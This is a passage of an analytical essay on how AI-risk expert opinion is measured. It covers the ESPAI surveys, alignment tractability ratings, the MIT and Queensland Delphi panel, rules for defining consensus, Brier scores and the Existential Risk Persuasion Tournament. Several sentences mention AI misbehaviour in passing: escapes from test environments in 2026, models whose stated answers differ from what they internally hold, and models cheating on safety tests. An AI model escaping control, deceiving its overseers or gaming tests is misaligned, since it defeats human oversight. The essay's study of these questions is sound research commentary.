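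The wording of the general version didn't change between 2023 and 2024, so it can't explain why the median doubled from 5% to 10%. But the doubling makes the shift in opinion look larger than it was, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%. If the share of respondents who say 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%, and everyone else says 5% or less, the median can jump from 5% to 10%. The mean for the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, according to Portfolio, so researchers probably became only somewhat more worried.

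### What happens when researchers choose the worry

In all these questions, the organisers name a catastrophe and respondents say how likely it is. The University College London survey also included an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that 3.4% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk. The most common worry was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

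Karanam answers the question in the title by saying that the survey "suggests not". This goes too far, because asking people for the one worry that comes first to mind doesn't measure how likely they think other dangers are. Suppose all 100 researchers in a department put the chance of extinction at 10%, but 97 of them worry more about fake news, which they see every day. Only 3% would name extinction as their main worry, even though the median estimate of the risk is 10%.

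ESPAI's respondents show the same pattern within a single survey. In the 2024 edition, their median estimate for the probability of extinction or a similar outcome was 10%. In the same edition, 83% thought AI-assisted false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, but only 46% said the same about a powerful AI with badly set goals. So researchers can take a catastrophe seriously and still rank it below several other problems.

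The 3.4% for existential risk also depends on how the answers were sorted into categories, which Karanam mostly did by hand. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were separate categories. Together with existential risk they come to at most 10.4%, about the same as malicious use at the top of the table. One respondent wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability in every area, is approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety". This answer went under "safety", another separate category (1.6%), though it could equally have gone under alignment. Merging malicious use with misuse would put those two far ahead again, so the ranking mostly reflects how finely Karanam divided each subject.

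Still, the answers to the open question give some reason to doubt the answers to the closed ones. Someone who believed in a 10% chance of extinction would probably mention it when asked about their worries. A commenter under *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the numbers most machine-learning researchers give in surveys don't represent probabilities they actually hold. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich similarly told Scientific American that he doubts most respondents perform a careful risk analysis.

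The medians stay at 5% or 10% from version to version, whereas one might expect them to vary more if these critics are right. But people with no settled view might also produce stable medians by all picking a small round number above zero. The 3.4% is compatible with the 10%, but it makes it harder to treat the 10% as a belief that guides what these researchers think about or do.

Questions about policy have the same difficulty. In ESPAI's 2024 edition, respondents chose the pace of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity's future: 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Many researchers may have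 changed their minds in the meantime, especially after the escapes from test environments in 2026. But "frontier AI development" is narrower than "global AI progress", and a person can favour slowing the most advanced projects while hoping that AI in general moves quickly. Measuring how much opinion has moved would require putting the same question to the same kind of sample again.

### What researchers say about solving the problem

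A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 10% might think the safety problems are easy but companies will be careless, or that they are impossible to solve but nobody will build dangerous systems. Finding out whether experts expect a solution requires asking about the problems themselves.

ESPAI comes closest with three questions about an argument by Stuart Russell. Roughly, Russell argues that an AI system will pursue the objective its designers wrote down, and if they left out something people care about, the system may sacrifice it. A system with the sole objective of shortening hospital waiting lists, for example, could make the lists harder to join. The summary that respondents read puts it as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Grace and colleagues then asked:

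- "Do you think this argument points at an important problem?"
- "How valuable is it to work on this problem today", compared with other problems in AI?
- "How hard do you think this problem is, compared to other problems in AI?"

In a 2023 survey, 41% of respondents called the alignment problem very important, and another 13% put it among the most important problems in the field. Some 36% thought it was harder than other problems in AI, and another 21% thought it was much harder. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems.

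Researchers rated the difficulty of alignment only relative to other problems in AI, many of which have been solved, so we can't infer from their answers whether they think alignment has a solution. Someone who thinks it needs ten more years of hard work and someone who thinks it is impossible could both choose "much harder".

The answer about value is also ambiguous. Respondents may think that useful work has to wait for more advanced systems, that enough people are already working on the problem, or that it is hopeless. Most respondents do care about safety, since in the 2024 edition 72% wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. That question defined safety much more broadly, including policy research and making models easier to understand, and the comparison was with the present level of effort rather than with the rest of AI.

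Another ESPAI question is better because it specifies an ability and a date. Respondents judged how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices. Only 20% of the 912 respondents thought this more likely than not. This is a fairly clear negative forecast about one of the technical problems described earlier, systems whose reasoning nobody can check.

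Respondents gave a median answer of about even odds when asked whether at least some leading systems in 2043 would be trustworthy in explaining their actions. This question allows fifteen more years than the one about "typical" systems, but "at least some" is also a much easier test. The gap between the two answers therefore does not measure how much progress respondents expect in those years.

AE Studio asked a more direct question in its 2024 survey of alignment researchers, who rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that alignment research is on track to solve alignment. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop report that the researchers generally did not agree, and conclude that the field should try more neglected approaches. AE Studio works on such approaches itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

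The company reads disagreement with the statement as a judgment that current methods are wrong, but researchers could disagree for other reasons. They might think that the methods are right but the field has too few people, that AI is advancing too fast for any methods to be ready, or that alignment is impossible. If the field is too small, it needs more money. If AI is advancing too fast, it needs to slow down, which roughly two-thirds of these researchers seemed to support. If alignment is impossible, neither more money nor a slowdown would solve it.

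It is also unclear whether the survey statement included a deadline. Berg and colleagues give it without one when they describe the survey, but elsewhere they report the result as a view that current research won't solve alignment before AGI arrives. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 and a solution in 2060 might agree that current research will solve alignment, but would reject the claim that it will do so before AGI. Most respondents did not expect AGI within five years, so their pessimism doesn't seem to come only from a belief that it was about to arrive.

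### Important, but not tractable for ten million dollars

A more careful approach is to ask separately how much a solution would help and how much progress the field could make with a stated amount of effort. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) did this for 105 areas of research on the reliability and security of AI. Each of the 53 experts rated areas they knew well by scoring their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5.

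The statement about importance was that solving an area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage). The statement about tractability was that about $10 million of additional funding over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements".

Of the 53 experts, 52 found at least one area worth funding, rating it 4 or higher on both scales. Experts who rate their own field are in effect being asked whether someone should give it $10 million, so their favorable ratings are less informative than their judgments that the money wouldn't be enough. O'Brien and colleagues found eight areas that the experts rated as highly important but not tractable on this scale.

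Some of the eight are security engineering, such as controlling access to a model or making sure nobody has tampered with its hardware and software on the way to the data centre. Others concern a deeper understanding of models, such as "eliciting latent knowledge", which means extracting the information a model holds internally even when its stated answer is different.

These areas are intractable for different reasons. Engineers know in broad terms how to secure a supply chain, but it takes years and costs far more than $10 million. It isn't clear that anyone has a method for eliciting latent knowledge that would work on any budget. More money could solve the first problem but not necessarily the second, yet both get the same low score.

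O'Brien and colleagues rank the areas by multiplying importance by tractability, so an area that scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability gets 10 points, while an area that scores 3.5 on both gets 12.25. They acknowledge that their definitions put long-term work at a disadvantage. This ranking is reasonable for a funder with $10 million to spend by a deadline, but the importance scores alone are a better guide to which problems most need solving.

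The scores are also imprecise. The experts made 546 assessments, about five per area, and only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area. If one of three raters changes a 4 to a 2, the average falls by two-thirds of a point, which could easily move an area from one group to another. The list of eight is therefore better evidence that experts distinguish importance from tractability than of exactly which problems belong on it.

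### Three meanings of "solvable"

People who ask whether a safety problem is solvable may want to know whether a solution is possible in principle, whether someone will probably find one before a certain date, or whether the current level of effort is likely to produce one. Yampolskiy's claim that alignment can't be solved is about possibility. OpenAI's goal of solving it within four years was about a date. AE Studio's phrase "on track" seems to be about current effort and to imply a date.

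Take a vague question such as "Can we solve the problem of AI systems that give false reasons for their decisions?" To make it precise, the survey first has to say what would count. Suppose it describes a method that can tell, correctly in at least 99 of 100 cases, whether a model's explanation matches the computation behind its decision, and that outside teams have confirmed on models the inventors had never seen. Experts may dispute whether such a method would be a full solution, but at least they would all be estimating the same thing. The vague question then becomes three:

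1. What is the probability that such a method is possible at all, given unlimited time and money?
2. What is the probability that someone will have demonstrated one by 31 December 2035?
3. Suppose that funding and the number of researchers working on the problem stay at their 2026 level. What is the probability that someone will have demonstrated one by 31 December 2035?

If one researcher answers 90%, 40% and 15%, and another answers 45%, 40% and 38%, a survey that asked only the question about 2035 would show complete agreement. But the first researcher is fairly sure that a method exists and thinks that finding it in time depends on the field growing. The second doubts that a method exists, but expects that if one does, today's researchers will probably find it. They would give a government quite different advice about whether to spend more on the problem.

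Organisers can also check the answers for consistency. Nobody can demonstrate an impossible method, so the first probability, that a method is possible in principle, should never be lower than either of the others. If many respondents break this rule, they have misread something or haven't thought about it much. The first estimate is also hard to test, because failed attempts can't prove that a method is impossible, although a successful demonstration would prove that it is possible.

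Changing the deadline in the question from 2035 to "before AGI" would cover what matters, whether the method arrives before the systems that need it, but each respondent would then have to guess when AGI will arrive. That guess depends on how the survey defines AGI. ESPAI's 2024 respondents would expect it in about 18 years if it means machines that do every task better than humans, but in about 74 years if it means machines that can take over every occupation. A method that takes thirty years to develop would be too late under the first definition and more than forty years early under the second.

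## Delphi panels and the thresholds that define consensus

A Delphi study is a survey in several anonymous rounds, in which participants see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Experts can therefore correct an answer if they misread a question or had never come across the best argument against their view. An ordinary survey doesn't allow this, because it records what each expert thinks before hearing anyone else's reasons. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the original version, and Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an experimental use of it in 1963.

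A Delphi study usually runs like this:

1. The organisers choose a panel and write the questions. Each member answers alone, normally with a rating on a scale, and gives reasons in writing.
2. The organisers remove the names and send the group's ratings and reasons back to everyone.
3. Members answer the same questions again. They can change a rating, keep it, or argue against the reasons they have just read.
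4. The organisers repeat the exchange until a stopping rule tells them to finish.

Many organisers fix the number of rounds beforehand, often at three, while others stop once the panel agrees. *Workplace Strategies to Reduce Burnout in Veterinary Nurses and Technicians* defined consensus as at least 75% of the panel endorsing an item in two consecutive ratings, and the organisers cancelled the remaining rounds once the panel reached it. Requiring two consecutive ratings is sensible because ratings vary slightly between rounds, so a panel just below the threshold will probably cross it by chance if the organisers keep asking. A panel also needs a way to finish without agreement. The chronic pelvic pain panel in *Developing the FIGO‐IPPS "R U MOVVING SOMe" classification system* had until the third round to agree.

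Anonymity is meant to avoid some well-known problems of meetings, where senior people tend to dominate, junior people hesitate to contradict them, and anyone who has taken a public position has a reason to defend it. Repeated rounds also help with disagreements that exist only because panelists understood a term differently. But anonymity conceals only who holds a view, so a member who learns that 80% of the panel disagrees with them can still feel pressure to change their answer.

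### The MIT and Queensland panel

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026 by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, used this method. Its panel of 272 experts from 37 countries included few employees of frontier AI companies. They considered 24 risks, from discrimination and fraud to AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The three rounds were held in September, October and November 2025, and 214 experts (79%) completed all of them.

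Panellists needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, government agency or think tank, or at least three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. The organisers invited people from a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached others through professional networks, and posted a self-nomination form. They could track replies only from people who were in the database or nominated by colleagues, and 163 of those 826 people (20%) completed the survey. About 40% of the panel therefore seems to have been recruited in ways that have no known response rate, so nobody can calculate even a worst-case range for non-response bias. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a study of AI risks may be more worried than other experts.

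Panel members gave detailed ratings only for risks on which they claimed expertise. The number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for AI systems whose decisions nobody can explain. This avoids guesses from people outside the field, but specialists in a risk may also be the people most alarmed by it.

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, under two scenarios. Under business as usual, in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, the average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for "dangerous capabilities" (21.5%), meaning AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm. It was 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for power centralisation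 and 16.6% for competition between developers.

The other scenario assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks. Expected severity fell for every risk, and the probability of catastrophe from competition between developers fell by 10 percentage points to 7%. The probability of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The researchers deliberately left "pragmatic" vague, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies.

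"Catastrophic" here includes an existential threat to humanity, but also more than a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so the 21.5% can't be compared with ESPAI's 10% for extinction or similar disempowerment. The organisers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that in a year. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level of their own.

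The panel also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups were to each risk and how responsible they were for dealing with it. AI users and the people affected by AI decisions had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk. Developers of general-purpose AI had median responsibility ratings of 4 or 5, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Among sectors, information, finance and national security had the highest vulnerability ratings. When all 272 experts picked up to three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%.

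The project's results page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that 18 of 24 risk domains "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. These probabilities are the panel's average estimates, and the researchers chose specialists in AI risk over forecasters with a record of accuracy. The page also says the experts point to the need for enforceable rules and international coordination. This may well be right, but the researchers inferred it from the ratings, as the experts never rated policies.

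The researchers also didn't ask how tractable any risk is. The risks that fell furthest in the second scenario may be the easiest to reduce, or they may have had more room to fall, since a risk that starts at 21% can fall further than one that starts at 8%. The researchers say their design can't separate these explanations. So the study gives a government a ranking of dangers but doesn't show whether anyone is close to solving one. O'Brien and colleagues' survey is more useful for that purpose because it scored importance and tractability separately.

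### When forty ratings count as consensus

For vulnerability and responsibility, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median and more than 60% falling exactly on it.

Suppose 40 experts rate how responsible AI developers are for one of the risks, on a scale where 4 means "highly responsible" and 5 means "primarily responsible." After reading the comments, four of them change their rating from 4 to 5.

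| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 2 | 0 | 4 | 26 | 8 |
| After the move | 2 | 0 | 4 | 22 | 12 |

Before the move, the median is 4. Of the 40 ratings, 38 (95%) are within one point of the median and 26 (65%) are exactly 4. Both conditions hold, so the panel has reached consensus.

After the move, the median is still 4 and 95% of the ratings are still within one point of it. But only 22 of the 40 ratings (55%) are on the median, so they no longer count as consensus. Yet 34 of the 40 experts think developers are highly or primarily responsible, as many as before, and the four who moved now hold developers more responsible. The experts disagree about the degree of responsibility, which would not matter to a minister who only wants to know whether to regulate developers.

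The paper also states the rule inconsistently. The main text requires more than 60% of ratings on the median, a supplement on study design gives more than 50%, and the figure captions mention only the 90% condition. The four experts' move breaks the consensus under the first version but not under the other two. The researchers have made their data public, so readers can check a particular item by counting its ratings.

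The supplement explains why a second condition is needed. If 13 experts choose 3, 14 choose 4 and 13 choose 5, every rating is within one point of the median, but the panel is split three ways. Requiring a majority to choose the median excludes this case, and a 50% threshold would be enough.

The researchers found more consensus at the ends of the scale. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". They conclude that experts agree most about who is highly vulnerable. If they applied the condition about the median, part of this difference comes from how medians work. The scale stops at 5, so a median of 5 means that more than half the panel chose exactly 5, which puts the item close to consensus. With a median of 3, ratings can spread out on both sides, leaving few at exactly 3.

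The researchers set no consensus threshold for severity and reported averages instead, because each expert had given a spread of probabilities rather than one rating. This is defensible, but the study therefore doesn't show whether experts agree about how likely a catastrophe is, which is the question closest to what campaigners want to know.

An average can hide two opposing camps, as with the ten researchers in the earlier example. For dangerous capabilities, the paper reports an average of 21.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. With about 120 raters, an interval that wide implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 26 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Many experts must therefore have answered far below 21.5%, and some far above it. The researchers also report that experts "diverge sharply" on how much probability to give to catastrophic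 outcomes.

### Other panels, other thresholds

In 2014, Diamond and colleagues published a systematic review of how Delphi studies define consensus. According to *Use of Delphi in health sciences research*, the review found that nearly every study used its own standard, and about 26% didn't define consensus at all. Some studies measure the share of the panel that gives the same rating or agrees with a statement. Others require the median to reach a certain level, or the ratings to be close together.

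Delphi studies that define consensus by the share of experts who agree often require 70%, 75% or 80%, according to *Effective components of integrated motivational interviewing and cognitive behavioural therapy*, which used 80% because it was the strictest of these. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* used 85% because its panel was fairly small. *Developing a socio-ecological framework for promoting physical activity among Chinese children* changed its rule between rounds. In the first round, 80% of the experts had to rate an item 4 or 5. In the second, an item needed an average rating of at least 4, the top rating from at least half the panel, and a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of no more than 0.25.

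The 40 ratings from the example give different verdicts under these rules, if a rating of 4 or 5 counts as agreement:

| Rule | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| 90% within one point of the median, over 60% on it | Consensus | No consensus |
| 90% within one point of the median, over 50% on it | Consensus | Consensus |
| 80% rate the item 4 or 5 | Consensus | Consensus |
| 85% rate the item 4 or 5 | Consensus, with nobody to spare | Consensus, with nobody to spare |
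| Average of at least 4, half the panel at 5, low variation | No consensus | No consensus |

The panel fails the last rule because only 20% and then 30% of the experts chose 5. That rule may suit a study meant to produce a short list of essential items, but it would be an odd test of agreement, because a panel in which all 40 experts chose 4 would also fail.

Some researchers grade the strength of consensus. *Management of Insomnia Complaints by Non‐Sleep Specialist Physicians* rated a statement as having "strong consensus" if more than 75% of the scores were at least 7 out of 9 and the median was at least 8, and "good consensus" if the statement met only one of these conditions. Readers can't distinguish the two grades if a newspaper reports only "consensus".

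No single threshold is correct, so it matters when the organisers choose one. *A comprehensive mobility discharge assessment framework for older adults transitioning from hospital-to-home* describes setting the criterion in advance as a sign of a good Delphi study. Suppose a team finishes its last round and finds that 72% of its panel thinks a certain method can control advanced AI systems. If it has not already set a threshold, it can announce a consensus by adopting 70% or report a divided field by adopting 75%, and both figures have plenty of precedents. A verdict reached this way is worthless because it depends on what the team wanted to say. The 72% is still informative, and the team should publish it whichever threshold it uses.

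The temptation to choose a threshold that suits the result would be much greater if a law depended on it. If a ban on superintelligence were to end once there was "broad scientific consensus", a company that wanted to build it would have a strong reason to argue for a threshold just below the latest result, and a campaigner who wanted to keep the ban would have a strong reason to argue for one just above.

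Organisers can also fix a rule in advance and then relax it for particular items. In the study of Chinese children, the researchers occasionally kept an item that narrowly failed one condition, if they considered it essential to their theory and the experts' comments on it were favourable. To their credit, they disclosed this, but they had replaced the rule with their own judgement for those items.

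### Learning, conformity or departure

When a panel's ratings move closer together between rounds, the members may have learned from each other or given in to the majority. The ratings may also have converged without anyone changing their mind, because the people who disagreed stopped answering.

Departures alone can greatly increase measured agreement. The MIT panel lost 58 of its 272 members. Suppose all 272 had rated an item in the first round and 190 of them (70%) had agreed on it. If the 58 who left were all dissenters, the same 190 people would make up 89% of the 214 who remained, enough to pass an 80% threshold that the panel had failed before.

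If organisers keep each person's ratings from every round, they can easily test whether agreement rose because people changed their minds or because dissenters left. They can do this by recalculating first-round agreement among only the people who finished. Suppose 89% of them agreed in the final round. If 89% also agreed in the first round, the discussion didn't raise agreement among them, but if only 70% did, some of them changed their ratings. Organisers can also ask people who leave for a final rating, or at least compare their early answers with everyone else's.

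In a Delphi panel, it is hard to tell learning from conformity, because both usually move experts towards the majority. Experts in the minority can be swayed by a good argument, or just by a chart showing that most of the panel disagrees with them. Written reasons help a little. An expert who changes a rating from 2 to 4 and names the experiment that convinced them has probably learned something, but one who gives no reason may have learned or simply conformed.

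An experiment could better show whether panellists converge because they are persuaded or because they conform. The organisers would randomly divide a panel into three groups. After the first round, one group would see only the ratings, another only the reasons, and the third nothing, and then everyone would answer again. If the ratings group converged as much as the reasons group, the ratings alone would be enough to produce agreement, and conformity would be a serious worry. The third group's answers would show how much people change their minds just from having more time to think. The organisers could also ask everyone again six months later without showing the group's answers, since people who had only gone along with the majority would be more likely to drift back to their original views.

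If panellists converge because they are learning, their answers should also become more accurate. Organisers can check this by including some questions whose answers will be known within a year, such as whether a particular safety test will still detect cheating in the next generation of models. If the panel's answers to these questions converge without becoming more accurate, its agreement on the other questions deserves less trust.

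*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes comments from some experts who had evidently read the feedback and held to their own views. One was surprised that so few others thought the arts and recreation sector was at very high risk from toxic content. Another dismissed the claim that bias comes from choices about training as "a mere hand-waving argument". The researchers picked a few comments for each risk, partly for clarity and concreteness, so we can't tell from them how common such resistance was.

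Two details of the procedure could have affected how people revised their answers. The survey software filled in each person's earlier ratings, so anyone in a hurry could leave them unchanged, and stable ratings might reflect haste as much as conviction. In at least some of the feedback, an AI-generated summary appeared above the experts' comments. Members could open the full comments, but those who read only the summary saw the arguments that a language model had selected, although a short summary is probably better than a long list that nobody reads.

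### Panels that look for disagreement

All this applies when the organisers want agreement. In a Policy Delphi, a variant from around 1970, they instead look for the main positions on a policy question and the reasons for each. Panellists still answer anonymous questionnaires in rounds, but the study can succeed even if they end up divided.

In mid-2024, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues used a Policy Delphi to study the future of AI regulation in Europe (*Governing rapid technological change*, 2025). They invited 203 experts from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Of these, 22 answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve people answered both, so 29 took part in total.

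Several of their choices would be faults in a Delphi study that aimed at consensus. They admitted new people in the second round to widen the range of views. They wrote new questions based on the first round's general findings instead of sending its results back in full. With so few people answering twice, and different questions in each round, nobody could measure whether the panel converged, though this matters much less for a study meant to collect arguments.

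Ojanen and colleagues' questionnaire asked about probability and desirability separately. For example, respondents judged how likely the EU was to set up citizen panels or similar ways for the public to take part in AI governance, and how desirable that would be. This separation is the questionnaire's most useful feature, because a single question about whether someone "supports" citizen panels would have mixed the two judgements together. Ojanen and colleagues found that the policies the experts most wanted, including greater citizen participation, were often ones they thought less likely to happen.

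Although the study set out to map disagreement, it also measured agreement. On a five-point scale, it counted consensus as low if more than 60% of the panel was on the same side, medium if more than 70% was, and high if more than 80% was. In a panel of 22, one person can decide between medium and high consensus, because 17 people are 77% and 18 are 82%. Ojanen and colleagues also write of a "strong consensus" that AI will bring significant transformations and risks within two decades, but the figure they print for each is only "≥50%".

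The panel did agree on one important point, that whether European AI regulation stays useful as technology changes will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its technical details or scope. Agreement is more convincing when nobody steers the panel towards it than when it follows several rounds of feedback, but 29 people are too few to represent European experts in general.

The right kind of panel depends on what the experts disagree about. The MIT researchers argue that disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk is largely factual, so better evidence could in principle resolve it, but that disagreement about who is responsible is largely about values, which more data won't settle. They suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on their dispute, may resolve some disagreements that a Delphi study can't.

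The condition in the *Statement on Superintelligence* combines a question of fact with a question of values. The factual question is whether a control method would work on a superintelligent system, and a panel that exchanges evidence over several rounds might make progress on it. The question of values is how small the remaining risk has to be before anyone may go ahead. If Bengio and Russell sat on a panel and still disagreed about that after three rounds, it would not mean that either had misunderstood the evidence. Pressing them towards a common rating would only hide the choice that a government has to make.

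## Forecasting tournaments and standing panels

The organisers of a forecasting tournament write resolution criteria for each question (the conditions under which it counts as yes, no or void), wait for the outcome, and then score how close each person came. The scoring gives participants a reason to look things up, and the organisers learn whose forecasts have been accurate. Surveys and Delphi studies don't check answers against outcomes, so a respondent who says 10% loses nothing if a more careful person would have said 1%.

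### The Brier score

The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, take the probability the forecaster gave, *f*, and subtract the outcome, *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Square the difference, then average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²

A lower Brier score is better, and zero is perfect. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that an AI model will pass a certain exam by the end of the year and a 70% chance that a parliament will pass a certain law. The model passes the exam, but the law fails. Her scores are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so her average is 0.25. Someone who answered 50% both times would get the same average, because her error on the law cancelled her gain on the exam.

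A forecaster can't improve her expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating or hedging. If she believes the chance is *p* and reports *f*, her expected score is *p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*², which equals *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². She can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when *f* = *p*. If she believes the chance is 70%, her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 50% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

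Scoring and prizes don't work for forecasts of human extinction. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to calculate scores or collect a prize, so a forecaster who cares only about the prize should report a 0% chance, because that is the best answer in every future where prizes are paid. Questions about 2100 are also a problem because most of today's adults will be dead before the organisers can score the forecasts.

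Even an organiser who waited until 2100 would learn little from the result. If one group puts the chance of extinction by then at 3%, another puts it at 0.38%, and humanity survives, the groups' Brier scores will differ by less than 0.001. An observer who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right should then favour the lower estimate by 50.7% to 49.3%. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes the same point about these two figures, which come from a real tournament.

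It takes around 100 separate questions to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky guessers, according to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, but extinction provides only one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), co-written by Philip Tetlock, the psychologist known for his research on superforecasters, concludes that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

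### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock's research team still held a tournament on existential risk, with some changes to the incentives. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts for policy, ran this Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. An open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts on AI, nuclear war, climate or biology.

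*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages of a forecasting tournament. Everyone first forecast alone. The organisers then formed separate online teams of superforecasters and experts. Later they merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and members debated again before submitting new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions. The organisers paid for accuracy on the near-term questions and for arguments that persuaded others.

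Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts for harm caused by AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
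| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both medians are below the 5% or 10% that researchers typically gave in ESPAI, but ESPAI's question also included permanent disempowerment and usually set no deadline. In XPT, an outcome where AI systems held all the power and a billion people lived on under their control would not count as extinction.

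Only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question, and they may not be typical of the field. About 42% of all experts in the tournament had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial machine learning expertise, though he met only a small fraction of the participants.

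The two groups agreed more about what to do. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Four months of argument

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) barely converged, whereas the worry with a Delphi study is that panellists converge for bad reasons. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and rewards for good arguments.

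They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when a question is so remote that they will never be embarrassed by the answer. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were.

The first observation is weak evidence, because anyone who sincerely expects AI to become dangerous only after 2040 would forecast the same way. The second is better evidence, because although a person can be right about the danger and still misjudge what colleagues think, such mistakes should be less common after months of debate.

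Participants who commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* blamed the tournament's format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics and recalled that replies often took more than a week, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Most of his dozen teammates were anonymous. Another had never seen both sides change their minds in a written comment thread and had wanted to arrange calls. McCluskey thought the debate was spread too thinly over the 59 questions and would have preferred to focus on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability.

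One commenter gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts, and suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas. If so, they may have been both more worried than the experts who left and harder to reassure.

Poor debating conditions may explain part of the failure, but the disagreement seems to be real. The Forecasting Research Institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and they mostly kept their forecasts. In a later project, the institute had 22 participants, some concerned about AI risk and others sceptical, debate only that topic.

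### Who was right about the near future

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Some are now available from the XPT, where 38 of 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025 (the figure of 172 presumably counts each deadline separately). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

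Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
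| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the average Brier score is about 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. A forecast of 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

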